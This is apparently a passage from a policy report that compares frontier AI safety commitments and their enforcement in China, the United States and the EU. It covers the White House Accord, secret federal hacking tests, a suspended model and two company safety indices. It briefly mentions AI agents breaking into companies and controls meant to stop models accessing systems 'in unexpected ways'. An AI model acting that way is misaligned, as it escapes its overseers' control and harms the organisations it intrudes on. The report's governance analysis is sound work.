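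DeepSeek's tiers might satisfy both conditions. A comparison with rival models is measurable, and few if any DeepSeek models would now reach the top tier. But because the tiers shift as rivals progress, a developer could meet both conditions every year while its models became steadily more dangerous. The European Commission would have to consider whether the remaining risk was acceptable, as well as how the tiers were defined.

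The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Open-source models are exempt from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. A Chinese developer can therefore face duties in Europe for an open-weight release that China's filing rules do not cover. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had that power for only four months, so there is little evidence of how strictly the Commission will use it.

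### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, while reports from December name SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord's four parts are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later.

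The accord set no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to these, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

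The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise by hiring one on 31 December, even if no audit report appeared for years. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* is more specific about the purpose of the controls, which should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is a concern about loss of control.

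The accord resembles the Chinese alliance's pledge more than California's law. In both the accord and the pledge, a government body brought large companies together to make a short list of promises, with no penalties for breaking them. The Chinese signatories promised safety teams two years before the accord. The American text goes further by involving outside auditors and the board, although an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has some of the incentives Concordia AI had when DeepSeek commissioned an assessment from it.

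### Secret tests and a suspended model

CAISI already tests some American models before release under voluntary agreements. On 2 June 2026, Trump created a second route for government testing with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation".

McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' capabilities. The NSA runs the tests. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) says companies may have to plan for up to 30 days of government access to a model. But Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening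 Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that taking part is voluntary and that the order disclaims any power to license models or clear them in advance.

US officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it covers hacking and came weeks after AI agents had broken into companies. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) found that large companies had read it by September, while open-source developers had mostly been left out.

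The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents on the US AI evaluation framework. The government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) says revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, in The Information, reports that the government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

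China is more open than the United States on this point. Anyone can read the standard behind China's filing tests, though the CAC keeps its own test questions secret. Hacking tests are reasonable to classify because publishing them would help attackers, as well as developers who want to train their models to the tests. That does not justify keeping the basic procedure secret, such as which models qualify and what happens after a bad result.

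The American government has also used export controls, which are binding, against a frontier model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to its strongest hacking model. Within days, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. By November Anthropic was offering a newer version, Fable 5.2, to the public. The Fable 5 suspension is the clearest public case of a government stopping a frontier model over security, and it happened under a president who opposes licensing.

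### Promises, enforcement and disclosure in three jurisdictions

| | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised | General pledges from the industry alliance, and detailed release conditions from DeepSeek | Detailed frameworks from leading companies, and the White House Accord | Measurable risk tiers from companies that sign the Code of Practice |
| Enforced | Filing for public chatbots, mainly with tests of content, and ethics reviews | State laws on frameworks and incidents, and occasional federal export orders | Duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, with fines |
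| Disclosed | The filing standard and the list of cleared services, but few safety results | Company frameworks and many test results, but not the federal testing framework | Full documents for the Commission, and summaries for the public where necessary |

In their commitments, American companies have published more detail about dangerous capabilities than Chinese companies, and for longer. Chinese companies have focused more on open weights because many of them depend on open releases. Companies in both countries make weak promises about internal use of their models. OpenAI was the only company in the Safety Index to explain how external testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it said that such testing finished only after its own staff had used the model widely for a period.

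Chinese regulators have the most routine power before a launch, but they use it mostly for risks outside frontier safety. If a model could help a student make a virus, a chatbot built on it could still pass China's filing tests, which do not require questions about biological weapons. California would require the developer to follow its own published threshold, even if that threshold was badly written. The EU would require the developer to assess and reduce the danger, whether or not the company had promised to. European law therefore requires the most of the developer in this case, although China would be better placed to keep the chatbot off the market if its officials decided to test for the danger.

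China, the United States and Europe differ in what they disclose. China publishes the test but withholds most of the results, and CAICT usually leaves out the models' names. American companies publish results, but the federal testing framework remains secret. In Europe, signatories of the code give their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office and need to publish summaries only if that would help to assess or reduce the risks. A European company that hasn't published a framework may therefore still have one.

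### How two indices score the companies

The *AI Safety Index* grades nine companies on a scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0). Its Summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts read evidence dated up to 3 June 2026 and graded the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

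The second index measures openness rather than safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 questions about training data, computing power, the model itself and how people use it, with one point for each satisfactory disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers changed the questions and companies. The company scores below come from AIgazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*, except for xAI's, which is in the paper. AIgazine is a minor outlet, but its figures match the averages in the paper.

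| Company | Country | Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Transparency Index, 2025 | Published its own safety framework by June 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | 46 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | 35 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | 2.01 | 41 (Google) | Yes |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | 31 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | Not scored | No |
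| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | 26 | No |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | 14 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | 32 | No |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | 18 | No |

One American company (xAI), one Chinese company (DeepSeek) and one European company (Mistral) failed the Safety Index. The Chinese companies did worse as a group, averaging 0.74 against 1.78 for the five American ones. The gap was smaller on the Transparency Index, where DeepSeek scored three points below OpenAI and one above Meta.

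Both indices may favour companies that produce Western-style documents. In the Safety Index, five of the ten information-sharing indicators record whether a company took part in particular initiatives: the G7's reporting scheme, the EU code, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey and a 2025 statement on superintelligence. China is not in the G7, and the Chinese industry alliance's pledge has no indicator of its own. The survey also has 16 questions about whistleblowing policies, about which Chinese developers have published very little.

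The grades for current harms are a useful check because they depend largely on how models perform in safety benchmarks. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, close to the C of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D-. But Z.ai and Alibaba both got an F for risk assessment, where reviewers mostly read what companies had written about their testing. The difference is probably partly because the two companies do more safety work than they publish, and partly because ordinary benchmarks are easier to pass than a serious test for weapons and hacking. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

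Scores in the Transparency Index depend partly on who prepares a company's report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, that wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the rest from public sources. The companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and the others averaged 25. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored slightly above the second group's average. But writing a report is also a choice to be open, so the difference between the groups is partly fair.

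DeepSeek earned four of the first 15 points in Stanford CRFM's scoring, two for explaining its use of AI-generated data and two for describing how and why it filters the data it collects. It earned no points for information about its web crawler, its licensed data or the people who label its data. These omissions have little to do with whether the model is dangerous, so a low score on these points is weak evidence of a safety problem.

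The Future of Life Institute took some steps to limit bias, giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation and including Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI on the panel. The results for xAI and Mistral are also evidence against a simple Western advantage, because both did badly despite working in legal systems the other reviewers knew well.

The scores are out of date for China. DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk, Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 and its guide to open-weight risks all came after the cutoff for evidence. If reviewers gave the new policy a C for safety frameworks instead of an F, DeepSeek's overall score would rise by at most a third of a point, to about 0.8. DeepSeek would barely pass, because the policy would do little for its scores in the other five areas.

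### Does state involvement explain the differences?

Mistral's record casts doubt on state involvement as the explanation for the Chinese companies' low scores. Both Mistral and Zhipu (Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments, and neither had published its own framework by June 2026. The Chinese state cannot be the reason in the case of Mistral, which lacks strong state ties. METR's list also includes G42, which published a framework despite its close ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates, so strong state ties evidently do not prevent a company from publishing one.

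Open weights explain part of the difference. A developer that cannot control its model after release has fewer safeguards to describe, and strict thresholds threaten its whole business. But Meta published a framework when it was a leading open-weight developer. Open developers also scored at both ends of the Transparency Index, with IBM and AI21 Labs averaging 81 and DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaging 30. Releasing weights does not seem to make a company either careful or secretive in other ways.

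A company with weaker models has less reason to write about catastrophe. This fits the timing in China, where Z.ai and MiniMax acted after their models became much better at hacking. It explains less well why a company would have no framework at all, since Naver in South Korea and Cohere in Canada published theirs without leading the field. Capability seems to affect when a company takes a danger seriously more than whether it can write a policy.

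Company size explains very little. Alibaba scored almost the same as Z.ai, a much smaller company. Writer and AI21 Labs, which are much smaller than Google, came second and third for transparency. Size may matter more in the future, because the heaviest duties in California and New York apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

**Legal liability** affects companies differently from a legal duty to publish a safety framework. All five companies in the Safety Index with published frameworks are American, and the reviewers noted that fuller versions appeared as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But the first framework appeared in September 2023, almost two years before the EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect and more than two years before California's law did, so publication duties are unlikely to explain why companies started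 writing frameworks. They probably do explain why companies keep updating them while weakening their promises to pause, since California requires a framework but not a pause commitment. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over suicides, which gives the companies a strong reason to address self-harm but a weaker one to test whether their models can help make viruses.

A state's demands seem to shape companies' safety commitments more than its closeness to the companies does. Chinese regulators ask for content tests, and developers prepare for them in detail. Until recently, the authorities did not ask for biological thresholds, and companies did not publish any. California asked for frameworks on catastrophic risk and can now legally hold companies to them.

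The Safety Index offers some support for this view. Its reviewers wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership, so the state may have raised their scores. The reviewers also called full deference to government guidance "complete passivity". A company that expects officials to tell it which risks matter may not look for others, which would fit reports that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a compliance task.

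This explanation is plausible but far from proven. The index covers only three Chinese companies, which also differ from the leading American companies in releasing open weights, having weaker models and facing different laws. DeepSeek's December policy is a better test than the scores, because no known rule required it. If other Chinese developers publish similar policies without an official request, the case for passivity will look much weaker.

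### Two opposed views of Chinese promises

In *Red Lines*, Daniel Remler (2026) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the strongest reasons for distrust. He argues that the Communist Party leaves no real boundary between itself, the state and private companies. A 2017 law requires every organisation to support state intelligence work, and the 2023 generative AI rules give authorities access to training data and model parameters. In his view, Chinese AI governance is "an instrument of political control", and China keeps terms such as "AI safety" vague abroad to hide what they mean at home.

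Remler's argument about national security also applies to company pledges. Even if DeepSeek's ethics committee sincerely decided that a model was too dangerous to publish, the security services could still ask for the model and use it for hacking. DeepSeek could neither refuse nor tell the public. An American company is freer to resist, as Anthropic showed when it turned down the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract.

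The argument is less persuasive as a reason to dismiss every Chinese promise. The party can overrule a company, but it could also use that power to hold the company to its word, and there is no known case of the party making a developer break a published safety commitment. Remler himself says that "practical friction" slows the military's adoption of civilian technology. Anyone can also test a model with open weights. If Moonshot says it left hacking data out of such a model, a laboratory abroad can measure the model's hacking skills without trusting Moonshot or the party.

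The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the more hopeful case in a memo that collects statements from Chinese leaders and scientists that go well beyond Xi Jinping's 2026 speech. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In November 2024, Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Two months later, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition between countries to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

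The best argument for taking these statements seriously is that they are consistent, come from very senior people and began before China had models near the frontier to defend. The willingness they express could matter a great deal, because American companies say they would support a pause only if developers in China and elsewhere stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

But a country that is behind also has a selfish reason to call for limits on the leader. MIRI collects statements and does not check what followed from them. Most of the statements concern international talks, preferably at the United Nations, and they do not commit any Chinese company to a test or a threshold. The most concrete example is the agreement on nuclear weapons, which does not address whether DeepSeek should publish a model.

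Remler and MIRI are therefore answering somewhat different questions. MIRI's evidence is a fair reason to try negotiating with Beijing, but it gives little reason to trust a safety assessment that a Chinese company keeps private, and Remler's warning is more convincing on that subject. If Chinese regulators publicly held back a popular model because it could help build weapons, that would be good evidence for the hopeful view. Evidence that officials had obtained a model after its developer judged it too dangerous to release would support Remler's view, though the public would be much less likely to hear about it.
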